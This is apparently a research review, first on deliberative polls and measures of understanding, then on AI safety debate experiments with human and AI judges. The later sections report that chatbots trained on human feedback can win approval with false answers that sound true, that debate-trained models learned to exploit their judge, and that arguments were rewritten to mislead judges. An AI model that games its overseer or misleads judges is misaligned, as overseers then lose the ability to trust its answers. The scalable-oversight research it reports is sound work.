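One problem with ratings of understanding is that the points on the scale have no defined meaning. If someone rates her understanding at 5 out of 7 and gets six out of ten questions right, an experimenter can't tell whether she was overconfident. The experimenter could instead ask her to predict how many of the ten she will get right, or to state how confident she is in each answer.

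Researchers can use those figures to check *calibration*, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If people are 80 percent confident in each of 50 answers, about 40 should be correct. If only 30 are, they were overconfident by 20 percentage points. Alavi and colleagues asked for a confidence rating after every quiz question but did not analyse the ratings, so we don't know whether the game players who felt they had learned little were also unsure of their answers.

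Comparing confidence with scores can mislead, because some of the people with the lowest scores understood more than their scores suggest and were unlucky on the day. They will look overconfident even if they judged their understanding correctly. Researchers disagree about how much of the overconfidence usually found among low scorers comes from this error.

Good calibration also doesn't prove understanding. Someone who knows nothing about road charges could guess on every yes-or-no question and report 50 percent confidence each time. She would probably get about half of them right, so her calibration would be nearly perfect.

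## Deliberative polls in Omagh and across Europe

People can't guess so easily if they have to supply the reasons themselves. *How Can You Think That?* (2013), a draft paper with a few figures still missing, describes an event in Northern Ireland. The organisers asked people to list the reasons on both sides of four school policies, whatever their own views. Owen, who opposes the road charge but understands the case for it, would do well on a question like that.

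The event was a *deliberative poll*, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin and his collaborators developed to find out what the public would think about an issue after learning more about it and talking it over. The organisers survey a random sample of people and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then meet to discuss the issue in small groups and question experts and politicians, before taking the survey again.

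### Listing the other side's reasons

Omagh is a district of about 48,000 people, both Catholic and Protestant. Its birth rate was falling, so its schools had to consider working together or merging. The organisers interviewed 568 parents of school-age children, and 124 of them spent a day discussing the matter. These 124 filled in a questionnaire at the end, and 93 answered it again a month later, when the researchers also surveyed a control group of 150 people.

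For each policy, people could list up to five reasons its supporters would give and up to five its opponents would give. The control group listed an average of 8.04 reasons out of a possible 40, or about one per question. The 124 participants listed 10.81, which is 34 percent more. The 93 who answered twice listed 11.03 on the day (37 percent more than the control group) and 9.43 a month later. By then, their lead over the control group had shrunk by about half and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

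These are the averages for all 124 participants at the end of the day:

| Policy | Reasons for (participants) | Reasons for (control) | Reasons against (participants) | Reasons against (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools for pupils of all abilities | 1.77 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 0.95 |
| Schools with a balance of Catholics and Protestants | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.98 | 1.35 |
| Some shared classes between partner schools of different religions | 1.37 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
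| Schools combining primary and older pupils | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Participants listed more reasons both for and against the first two policies than the control group did. On shared classes, they listed more reasons only in favour, and on combined schools they did not clearly list more on either side.

Many participants seem to have learned reasons against their own view. Those who had supported religiously balanced schools before the event listed an average of 2.00 reasons against them, while supporters in the control group listed 1.32. There is less evidence that opponents learned reasons in favour. They listed an average of 1.64, almost the same as the 1.63 listed by opponents in the control group. But most participants had initially favoured the policies, so the figures for opponents come from few people. Protestants learned at least as many reasons for mixing the two religions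 as Catholics did, although some Protestants might have felt that their shrinking community had more to lose from it.

The study's main weakness is that nobody asked the participants to list reasons before the event. The gain is therefore a difference between participants and controls, and part of it may have existed before the event. The two groups had similar levels of education and factual knowledge, but people who give up a day to talk about schools may also be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire. Participants' lists got shorter towards the end of the questionnaire, faster than the control group's did, which suggests that effort affected the counts. Declining effort could also explain some of the fall in the counts a month later, which otherwise looks like forgetting.

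Learning more reasons did not appear to change people's minds. Support rose significantly only for religiously balanced schools, by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a mediation analysis, the part of this gain that came through the number of reasons was 0.00. That isn't very surprising, since a person who learns two reasons for a policy and two against may have no more cause to support it than before. The researchers also measured reasons and attitudes in the same questionnaire, so even a strong link would not have shown which came first. People could have changed their minds for other reasons and then thought of arguments for their new views.

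### What a count of reasons misses

The Omagh questions resemble a measure called *argument repertoire*, which Joseph Cappella, Vincent Price and Lilach Nir introduced in 2002. It counts the relevant reasons people can give for holding their own opinion and for others holding the opposite one. Cappella and his colleagues used it in a study of online discussions during the 2000 American presidential campaign. People with higher scores were more likely to join the discussions and to speak in them, and taking part seemed to raise scores further. If people with higher scores were also more likely to take part in Omagh, some of the participants' lead over the control group existed before the discussions began.

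The measure has an advantage over a rating of agreement, because people can score well without accepting the other side's reasons. But listing reasons is closer to recalling an argument than to reconstructing it. Petra could score three for the road charge by writing "less traffic, faster buses, experts support it", while Nadia might score one for a single sentence explaining that a fee keeps some cars away and so speeds up the rest. The count doesn't measure whether either of them could judge how well the reasons support the conclusion.

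The scores also depend heavily on what the coders accept as a reason. In Omagh, a participant could get credit for writing that parents who want separate schools are bigots, although few of those parents would give that as their reason. The draft reports somewhat lower averages when such answers are excluded. The coders also sorted reasons into categories so broad that "it saves money" and "it is better for children of mixed marriages" both counted as "practical" reasons for balanced schools, although a person could easily accept one and reject the other.

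A stricter test is whether the other side would recognise its own view in what someone writes. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an *ideological Turing test*, named after Alan Turing's idea of testing whether a computer could pass for a person in written conversation. Someone answers questions as if she held a view she opposes. Judges who hold that view read her answers along with those of genuine believers and try to pick out the impostor. Caplan was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals could explain conservatives' beliefs much better than conservatives could explain liberals' beliefs, and he thought people should test such claims.

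The score needs a baseline because judges will sometimes reject a genuine believer. If they accept 80 percent of the genuine answers and 65 percent of the imitations, the imitators fall short by 15 percentage points, not 35.

Owen should be able to pass as a supporter of the road charge. A supporter pretending to be an opponent would fail if, like Luis, she wrote about a yearly tax on owning a car, at least if the judges knew the policy. But people pass the test by sounding like typical believers, who may not understand their own case very well. If most supporters of the charge are like Petra, a careful account of how slightly reducing traffic speeds up a crowded road might make the judges suspicious. Someone who is good at picking up slogans might fool them without following the reasoning. So the test is good at catching people who caricature a view, but passing it doesn't prove that someone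 can reconstruct the case for it.

### How opinions moved at Europolis

A larger deliberative poll, Europolis, has led to a longer dispute about why people change their minds at such events. In May 2009, shortly before the European Parliament elections, 348 people from across the European Union met for three days on the outskirts of Brussels to discuss immigration and climate change. They talked in 25 small groups, with interpreters, and questioned experts and politicians.

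Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, compared them with a control group of 729 people. Both groups answered a survey in April and again in August. These are some of the averages, on scales from 0 to 10:

| | Participants, April | Participants, August | Control, April | Control, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of immigrants | 5.47 | 5.79 | 5.08 | 5.10 |
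| Support for fighting climate change even if it hurts the economy | 5.87 | 6.32 | 5.56 | 5.80 |
| Seriousness of climate change | 7.53 | 8.26 | 7.49 | 7.62 |
| Feeling European | 7.11 | 7.53 | 6.76 | 6.83 |

Subtracting the control group's change leaves a rise of 0.30 in tolerance of immigrants and 0.21 in support for fighting climate change. Sanders estimated the two effects at 0.38 and 0.37 after adjusting for people's starting positions and for differences between the groups in characteristics such as age, education and politics. These modest effects were still present more than two months after the event. Participants also came to feel more European, though European identity was not one of the topics.

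### Five explanations that mostly failed

Sanders then tested five explanations of these shifts. One was that people who give up a weekend for politics change their minds more easily than others. He reweighted the participants to match the control group in gender, education and interest in politics, and the effects stayed about the same size. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because nobody knows how the people who stayed at home would have reacted to the same three days.

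Another explanation was that participants changed their views because they learned more about the issues. Their scores on a six-question knowledge quiz rose, while the control group's barely did. But participants who learned more did not reliably shift more on any of the eight attitudes Sanders examined.

He also measured the quality of the discussions by averaging participants' ratings of their own small group. Groups with higher ratings did not shift more. But the studies of ratings in the previous section suggest that people can enjoy a discussion that isn't good.

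If participants had been giving in to social pressure, they should have moved towards their group's average. Those who started above the average did move down on the seriousness of immigration, but they moved up slightly on the seriousness of climate change.

The last explanation was that participants found other people's arguments convincing. Sanders could not measure how strong the arguments were, so he used participants' ratings of how much the briefing documents, the experts, the politicians and informal conversations had helped clarify their thinking. People who valued the informal conversations became a little more tolerant of immigrants, and people who valued the experts became a little more satisfied with democracy in the EU. The other ratings had no clear effect.

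Sanders tested so many links that he expected three or four to look significant by chance. He found four, including the one on climate change that was in the wrong direction, and concluded that he had not explained why people changed their minds.

### Whether knowledge gain changes opinions

Other researchers see a larger role for knowledge in attitude change. In *Deliberation and Learning*, Luskin and Fishkin draw on 22 deliberative polls and report that the people who know most at the end often account for a disproportionate share of the overall attitude change.

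This finding is based on how much people knew at the end, whereas Sanders used how much they had gained. One argument for using the final level is that people who start out knowing a lot have little room to improve on a short quiz. But people who know most at the end are often those who knew most at the start, and they may differ from the rest in education or interest in politics. Sanders also tried the final level and got almost the same results. He checked whether learning mattered more when combined with other factors, such as a good discussion, and found little sign that it did.

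If learning moves people in opposite directions, the average change in opinion can hide its effect. The political scientist John Zaller found that knowledge can strengthen the views people already have, so learning may make tolerant people more tolerant and wary people warier. Luskin and Mohanty, in *How Deliberation Changes Policy Attitudes*, therefore used a more flexible model of Europolis. In it, the influence of people's values, such as environmentalism, on their opinions can vary with how much they learn and how much they are exposed to people unlike themselves.

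Smets and Isernia, in *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change*, found some support for Zaller's idea on one of the topics at Europolis. People's opinions on immigration came to match their existing leanings more closely, while their views on climate change and the EU became more nuanced. Leanings predicted attitudes far better than knowledge, which had a negligible effect. Part of that contrast arises because the questions about leanings and attitudes were so similar that the answers were bound to be correlated. To measure leanings on immigration, for example, the researchers asked whether it increases crime, then used the answers to predict whether people saw it as a threat to their culture or economy.

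A more basic limitation is that all these studies measured knowledge of facts. The Europolis quiz included questions about what a "Blue card worker" is and how many immigrants live in the EU. The Omagh researchers asked what share of schools had at least a tenth of their pupils from the other religion. A participant could learn these facts without being able to follow an argument for or against admitting more immigrants, or could come to understand such an argument and still get the Blue card question wrong. Sanders's results are evidence that learning a few facts did not drive the shifts, but they provide little evidence about whether understanding arguments did.

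### What people said in their groups

Transcripts of the discussions give more direct evidence about arguments. In *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) repeated Sanders's analysis of immigration with transcripts from 13 of the 25 groups. They replaced participants' ratings of the discussion with coders' scores for how well speakers justified their claims.

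People's opinions on immigration moved further in groups with better justifications, but not in any particular direction, as we would expect if people were responding to good arguments on both sides. With only 13 groups, however, the result is barely statistically significant. The justification scores may also reflect how people talk as much as how they think. Working-class participants from Central and Eastern Europe gave no justifications that the coders counted as sophisticated, but Gerber and colleagues are careful not to conclude that these participants reasoned less well.

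Westwood (2015) analysed who spoke to whom in an American deliberative poll held online in 2004, in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*. The 264 participants, in 15 groups, discussed topics such as Iraq and free trade by voice and could not see one another. About 90 percent of statements aimed at a particular person included some justification, compared with 69 percent of those aimed at the whole group.

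People who received more justified statements from members more liberal than themselves moved in a liberal direction on all four issues Westwood analysed. Statements from more conservative members had the opposite effect on three of the four. Gains on a 31-question test of political knowledge hardly predicted changes in opinion. Westwood suggests that knowledge may matter more in polls on obscure topics, where people arrive without firm opinions.

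*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, used an AI model to rate 6,232 statements from a 2021 online poll. The participants were 617 people from American colleges and universities, in 116 groups. The model scored each statement as opposing the proposal under discussion (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2), and rated it from 1 to 5 for justification and for novelty.

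The more support people voiced in a group, the more its average opinion moved in favour of the proposal. On the 0-to-10 opinion scale, the extra shift for each additional point of voiced support was about

1.60 + 0.47 × (*J* − *J̄*),

where *J* is the group's average score for justification and *J̄* is the average over all groups. If one discussion was half a point more supportive than another, its members should have ended up about 0.8 points more favourable, given ordinary justifications. If justifications in both groups scored a point above average, the difference should have been just over 1 point.

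Novel arguments showed no such effect, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be nearly as large as that of justification. The model also scored justification narrowly, by whether an argument included examples or anecdotes. A touching story about a cousin would score high, but a tight argument without an example might not. The finding could therefore mean that people respond to well-supported reasons, or only that they respond to stories.

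None of these studies can show that what people said caused others to change their minds. Someone who had come to like a proposal while reading the briefing might have praised it in the discussion and then rated it higher in the survey. Goyal and colleagues partly addressed this by looking only at members who had said nothing about a proposal. These members' opinions also moved with the support that others voiced, by 1.19 points for each point of support. So people probably did influence one another, but a silent member could have been following the majority without weighing its reasons.

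### Separating persuasion from noise

Some apparent changes of opinion are not changes at all. In a poll that Meta helped to run in 2022, Goyal and colleagues compared 6,342 participants with 6,101 people who only answered the surveys. They measured how far people had changed places with one another, using *Kendall's tau*:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

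Two people keep their order if the one who favoured a proposal more before the event also favours it more afterwards. On a typical question, tau was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group. With ties broken at random, about 62 percent of pairs kept their order among participants and 65 percent among controls. Discussion reshuffled opinions, but almost as much reshuffling occurred among controls, who had not taken part in it.

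A control group shows how much noise to expect on average, but not which individuals really changed their minds. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, developed a statistical method for separating real changes of mind from noise in small groups. They tested it on American town hall meetings about the federal budget, held on one day in 2010. The organisers randomly assigned people to tables of about ten, and 2,793 people at 339 tables said how far they agreed with six proposals, such as cutting defence spending or raising taxes on the rich. Most answered both before and after the discussion.

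The method treats each answer as a sum:

answer = constant + general left–right position + view on this proposal in particular + error.

Persuasion here means a change in either a person's general political position or her view of a particular proposal. Suppose a woman agrees with taxing the rich in the morning and is neutral in the afternoon. She may have ticked a different box without changing her mind. If her answers about defence and social spending have also moved to the right, her general position has probably changed. If only her answer on taxes has moved, but others at her table have moved the same way on taxes, the discussion of that proposal probably contributed to the change.

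Because seating was random, if people who sat with conservatives became more conservative than similar people who sat with liberals, their companions are the likely cause. Esterling and colleagues found both kinds of persuasion. They did not find *polarization*, in which liberals sitting among liberals become more liberal still, though earlier research on small groups had led many to expect it. When they applied an older method, which uses the raw answers, to the same data, they detected effects on only two of the six proposals, and on none after correcting for testing six at once.

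The town hall study did not use transcripts because the organisers could randomise who sat together but not what they said. The same objection applies to the three transcript studies. The town hall study has the opposite limitation, because it gives good evidence that people at a table influenced one another but doesn't show how. A participant would count as persuaded whether they copied the most confident speaker or followed that speaker's reasoning. Participants who thought the discussion was well informed were the most likely to accept policies that went against their initial leanings. This fits persuasion by reasons, but also deference to people who sounded well informed.

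### Whether briefing materials can frame a poll

In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested whether conversation protects people from one-sided framing. They used two versions of an article about a proposal to limit political donations, one presenting the issue as a matter of free speech and the other as a matter of limiting the power of special interests. Some participants gave their opinions without discussion, some talked with people who had read the same version, and some talked in groups that included readers of both.

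Without discussion, opinions depended on which version of the article people had read. Discussion removed this framing effect when groups included people who had read different versions, but not when everyone had read the same one. The effect also faded within days, even among people who had not discussed the issue, so a survey taken right after people read an article may exaggerate how much it changes their minds.

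Participants in a deliberative poll normally all get the same briefing materials, which give arguments for and against each proposal. Even a balanced booklet can frame an issue by deciding what the arguments are about. A booklet on road charges could set faster traffic against the cost to poorer drivers, or cleaner air against the cost to shops, and either version would look fair. Participants bring their own ideas to the discussion, so they are not quite like Druckman and Nelson's unmixed groups, but none of them has read a booklet that frames the issue differently.

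Some of the change in participants' opinions at Europolis came before the discussions. Average support for fighting climate change at the economy's expense was 5.87 in April and 6.29 when participants arrived. It peaked at 6.65 at the end of the event and fell to 6.32 by August. Almost all of the rise that lasted therefore came before the first small group met. The briefing materials, the election campaign or participants' own reading for the trip may have caused it. Support in the control group, which was not surveyed in May, had also risen by 0.24 by August. On immigration, however, only 0.09 of the 0.32-point rise came before arrival.

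Other evidence suggests the materials had little influence. Europolis participants who found the documents useful did not change their views more than others, and in Omagh, people who had read more of the briefing did not list more reasons. Still, the materials' framing could reach people who never read them, if those who had read them shaped how the group discussed the issue.

The academics who organise these events tend to be liberal, and Sanders thinks their outlook may affect participants despite their efforts to be neutral. This would help explain why people who came to talk about immigration and the climate went home feeling more European. He suggests running events that differ only in their general tone.

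Organisers could test the briefing materials more cheaply by writing two balanced booklets on the same proposal and randomly assigning one to each participant. Some groups would contain readers of only one booklet, and others would mix the two. If final opinions differed by booklet in the unmixed groups but not in the mixed ones, then giving everyone the same booklet, as organisers usually do, would leave in place a framing effect that discussion between readers of different booklets could have removed.

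## Human judges in debates about a text they cannot read

A deliberative poll can't show whether its participants ended up closer to the truth, because most of what they discuss has no agreed answer. In experiments by AI safety researchers, people also hear both sides and then decide, but the questions have known answers, so the researchers can count how often the right side wins.

AI companies train chatbots partly on human feedback. People compare answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This can raise approval without making the answers more correct, because people may prefer a false answer that sounds true. The danger grows when an AI system knows more than the people judging it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a remedy. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and point out each other's mistakes, and a judge who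 knows less than either decides between them. If lying is harder than exposing a lie, an AI trained to win such debates should learn to tell the truth.

### A hidden story, two answers and a few quotations

To test this idea now, researchers need judges who know less than the debaters, and questions whose answers the researchers themselves know. A story that only the debaters have read provides both. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters and ran each debate like this:

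1. The judge reads a question about the story and two possible answers, one of them correct, and says how likely each answer is.
2. Two debaters, who have the whole story in front of them, each defend one answer in an opening statement of up to 750 characters. Up to 250 of these can be quotation, which the software highlights so that the judge knows it is genuine.
3. The judge comments or asks questions and gives new probabilities.
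4. The judge either stops there or asks for another round, in which the debaters can answer each other.

The judge's score is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. A judge who asks for two extra rounds and ends at 80 percent for the correct answer scores −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. If the other answer was correct, the score is −2.32 − 0.10 = −2.42. Judges get the best average score by reporting what they really think and stopping when another round is unlikely to teach them much.

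*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example question about an alien ship that has trapped some humans. Is the ship mainly concerned with delivering them unharmed to its masters, or to bounty hunters? The writer defending the bounty hunter answer quotes the ship's worry that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and says that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. An opponent replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the ship: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

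Judges can't use general knowledge to answer questions about a text they cannot read. In 91 percent of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's first guess was between 45 and 55 percent.

### From no effect to 88 percent

The first experiments of this kind failed to show that debate helped judges. In Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues' *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges could search the story for 90 seconds, so it was not entirely hidden. The 194 judges were given the story alone in some tasks, the story and quotations chosen to support each answer in others, and in the rest the story, the quotations and a short written argument for each answer. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, judges were right 63 to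 70 percent of the time with the story alone, 72 to 74 percent with the quotations, and 68 to 72 percent with both the quotations and the arguments.

Neither writer had replied to the other, so the team next hired professional writers to produce counter-arguments. They chose the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. When judges had only a weak incentive to abstain if unsure, they answered correctly 74.8 percent of the time without arguments and 72.2 percent with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps good judges who had five minutes and could see the story needed little help from the arguments.

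Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story at all. They also recruited better debaters, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. For comparison, they invented *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who must defend one answer, with an even chance that it is wrong. The adviser may write twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge has as much to read as in a debate.

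Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. They ended debates after an average of 2.7 rounds and consultancies after 4. The difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant, and the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy four months after it started collecting debates. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges did no better with debate (78 percent right) than with consultancy (80 percent). GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated itself.

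AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a later version, GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. In the main test, 21 human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions and were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 78 percent with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers got 60 percent, presumably because some wrong answers sound less likely than the right ones. Readers with the whole story and no time limit get about 89 percent on questions of this kind, though probably more on the ones Khan's team selected.

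Letting judges question the debaters did not change accuracy. Combining several judges' verdicts, with more weight for the more confident ones, raised accuracy to between 95 and 98 percent, which means many of the mistakes must have been individual slips.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, this time with AI judges. Verdicts became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers were. This may be the paper's most encouraging result for anyone hoping to train AI systems through debate, because training on a judge's approval will make the systems more persuasive even if no one intends it.

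### When the judge can see everything

In all these experiments the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, and much of what they did for the judge was quote parts of it. An AI system that is better than people at mathematics has no hidden text to quote, and its judge may have every relevant fact and still be unable to follow the proof.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with AI models as judges. They used nine sets of questions, only three of which came with an article that the judge couldn't see. On those three, judges generally did better with debate than unaided. On the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the results were mixed. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, a similarly capable model, the gain could have been chance, and the weakest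 judge did worse with debate. Debate still beat consultancy throughout, but a judge who would have done as well unaided gained little from either.

These judges were AI models, and people might have done better or worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore calls for experiments with human judges. It also mentions a 2024 experiment in which people who couldn't program judged AI debates about code, with mostly negative results.

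Two later studies with human judges are more favourable. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Accuracy went from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. The debaters could cite scientific sources, so they still had some advantage in information. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the debaters' only advantage was that they knew more about topics such as supersonic aircraft, and judges still improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Both teams grouped judges by their prior beliefs, and Carro's team also asked some of them about related topics afterwards.

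AI developers have also begun to train models through debate. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives the first evidence that these models are less likely to earn high scores by exploiting the judge than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. They also cite a study in which debaters trained on mathematics problems became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge.

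### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Consultancy began as a comparison for debate, but it also tests deference, because it can show whether a judge believes a wrong adviser as readily as a right one. In effect, half of the judges get an adviser who is wrong. A judge who always believes the adviser, or never does, will be right half the time. To do better, the judge has to believe right advisers more often than wrong ones.

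Human advisers who were defending the wrong answer still fooled the judges of Michael and colleagues 40 percent of the time. Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to show what an adviser changed. Their judges answered both before and after the consultation, so one can work out how many already agreed with the adviser:

| | Agreed with the adviser before | Agreed with the adviser after |
|---|---|---|
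| Adviser was right (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser was wrong (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

Judges ended up siding with right advisers more often than wrong ones, but the gap was just as wide before the advisers had said anything, because judges already knew something about COVID-19. Right advisers won over another 22 percent of judges and wrong ones another 24 percent, so on average the advice was about equally persuasive whether it was true or false.

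These judges were not necessarily all deferring. An adviser defending a wrong answer can choose true evidence that points towards it, which may mislead even a judge who follows the reasoning carefully. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts and the judges' written explanations for every wrong verdict. In 74 percent of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of the adviser. Only 14 percent involved a judge who went along with the adviser despite having no plausible evidence, which is the clearest case of deference. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues said they found it hard to know whether an adviser was hiding something. If an adviser quotes nothing against his own answer, the text may contain no such evidence.

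Debate helps with this problem because the opposing debater has a reason to find the missing quotation. But consultancy, the method it is compared with, is rather easy to beat, since the adviser is wrong half the time and few people would keep consulting such an adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised consultancy as a benchmark.

Kenton and colleagues tried a more realistic version in which the AI adviser argues for whichever answer it would have chosen itself. On the questions with a hidden article, the adviser chose correctly 88 percent of the time, so a judge who always deferred to it would have scored the same. The AI judges found the adviser about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent was added to argue for the other answer, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. On questions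 with a hidden article, this made them less accurate overall than judges who heard only the adviser. As with the economists who predicted the effects of New York's toll, deferring to a source that is usually right can be the better policy, though a judge who always defers will never notice the source's mistakes.

### Whether judges know when they are right

Because judges give probabilities, researchers can check their calibration as well as their accuracy. Michael and colleagues used *expected calibration error*. They sorted verdicts into groups by confidence, such as 50 to 60 percent and 60 to 70 percent, and calculated

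ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*c* − *p*|,

where *n* is the number of verdicts in a group, *N* the total number, *c* the share of the group that was correct, and *p* the group's average confidence. The sum runs over all the groups. A score of 0 means perfect calibration.

Suppose that judges give 100 verdicts. In 40 of them they are 60 percent confident, and 26 of these (65 percent) are correct. In the other 60 they are 90 percent confident, and 48 (80 percent) are correct. Then

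ECE = 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| + 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| = 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08.

The judges were too cautious in the first group and too confident in the second. Both errors add to the total, so the score alone doesn't show which way judges tend to err.

The score was 0.11 for debates between people and 0.17 for consultancies with people. Part of that difference may come from the number of verdicts, because even perfectly calibrated judges will be a little off in each group by luck, and luck matters more in 96 consultancies than in 154 debates. Judges were overconfident at the top of the scale in both settings. When they were at least 95 percent sure after a debate, they were right 88 percent of the time.

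The judges in Khan and colleagues' study, by contrast, were somewhat underconfident after debates. They gave about two thirds of their verdicts with at least 75 percent confidence, and 94 percent of those were correct. This would be useful to an AI developer, who could send the doubtful cases to someone else.

### Reaching the right verdict without following the argument

Judges can be right and well calibrated without following the debaters' reasoning. In the debate about the alien ship, a judge who reads in a line of the story that the masters merely wish to question and examine the passengers can reasonably rule out bounty hunters. She may do so without reading the debaters' arguments.

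Several results suggest that much of the help judges get from debates comes from quotations. In the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, quotations raised accuracy but arguments did not. Of 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter said they had mistrusted and ignored the arguments, and these judges did no worse than those who had read them. When Khan and colleagues surveyed 16 of their judges, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations. The team also gave an AI judge only the arguments or only the quotations. Compared with having both, it did worse with only the arguments but better with only the quotations, because any free prose gave the debater on the wrong side more room to mislead.

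It is also unclear how much the debaters' replies to each other matter. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with giving an AI judge a separate case for each answer, written by advisers who have not seen each other's arguments. On easier questions, the judge was right 82.5 percent of the time with debate and 82.2 percent with the separate cases. On harder ones, debate had a small lead, 65.7 to 62.0 percent. Most of the benefit over a single adviser seems to have come from hearing both sides, with or without replies.

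Judges may also pick up clues about who is lying. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges advised by GPT-4 were right 87 percent of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74 percent when it defended the right one. GPT-4 lied so clumsily that a judge who noticed could safely choose the other answer. The judge deserves credit for a correct answer, but the same method would fail against a better liar.

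Michael and colleagues found that in 38 percent of mistaken verdicts on debates between people, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25 percent the judge had stopped after one round. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, the most common problem, found in 67 percent of the mistakes, was that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. But neither team analysed the correct verdicts in the same way, so a judge who sided with the right debater because that debater sounded more sincere would still count as a success.

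Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, did look at the reasons for both. They had AI models debate who committed the crime in one of four detective stories, which the 369 judges never saw. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment, by making them longer, filling them with professional jargon, building them on a fallacy, or repeatedly returning to facts from the opening statement.

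Judges were more likely to choose a side when its arguments had been rewritten. They chose the side that spoke first 66.9 percent of the time when that side had the rewritten arguments, and 49.7 percent when its opponent did. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average advantage a side gained from rewriting. The true effect could plausibly be as small as 3 points or as large as 14, and the study was too small to show that any of the four styles worked alone. The researchers had also kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average jargon-filled rewrite may have a smaller effect.

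Of the judges who explained their verdicts, 242 did so in English. The largest group, 92 people, wrote about who had the opportunity to commit the crime. Another 38 relied on a suspect's demeanour, and 17 had a hunch or gave no basis at all. One judge, a reserved person, admitted to being biased in siding with a porter who also seemed reserved. Only 17 people mainly assessed the two sides' arguments, and nine pointed to an inconsistency.

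The 56 judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Nearly all of that advantage comes from one story, so it does not show that judges should attend to physical evidence in general. In that story, about a stolen necklace, heel marks in the carpet identified the thief, and judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the rest. In a case about a missing student, those who relied on it did slightly worse than the rest. Judges who relied on physical evidence also chose the side with the rewritten arguments about as often as other judges did.

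Liu and colleagues also report that judges did better when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63 percent correct, compared with 41 percent). But the speaking order was fixed for each story, and that side went first in the two stories that judges found easiest, so the stories could explain the whole difference.

These judges were right only about 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance, and the most confident were right less than half the time. The researchers had made the task hard by choosing as the innocent suspect the one readers of the original story most often blamed. Each judge also saw only one real debate, after a short practice round, while the judges of Khan and colleagues had weeks of experience. Another difference that may matter as much is that the detective debates had no highlighted quotations to rely on, so the judges had to weigh the arguments themselves.

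A written reason is better evidence of understanding than a verdict, though people can invent a reason to justify a choice they made on instinct. An experimenter could also change a detail and ask what follows. Suppose the alien ship had said that its masters would sell the passengers to whoever offered the highest reward. A judge who had followed the debate should say that this strengthens the case for the bounty hunters, while one who had merely trusted the more confident debater would not know whether it mattered.

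## Human judges who start with a mistaken belief

Judges of a hidden story know nothing about it, so they have no opinion to give up. But Luis, who thinks the road charge is a yearly tax on owning a car, would come to a debate about it with a mistaken belief. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people to test whether debates between AI models can correct such beliefs.

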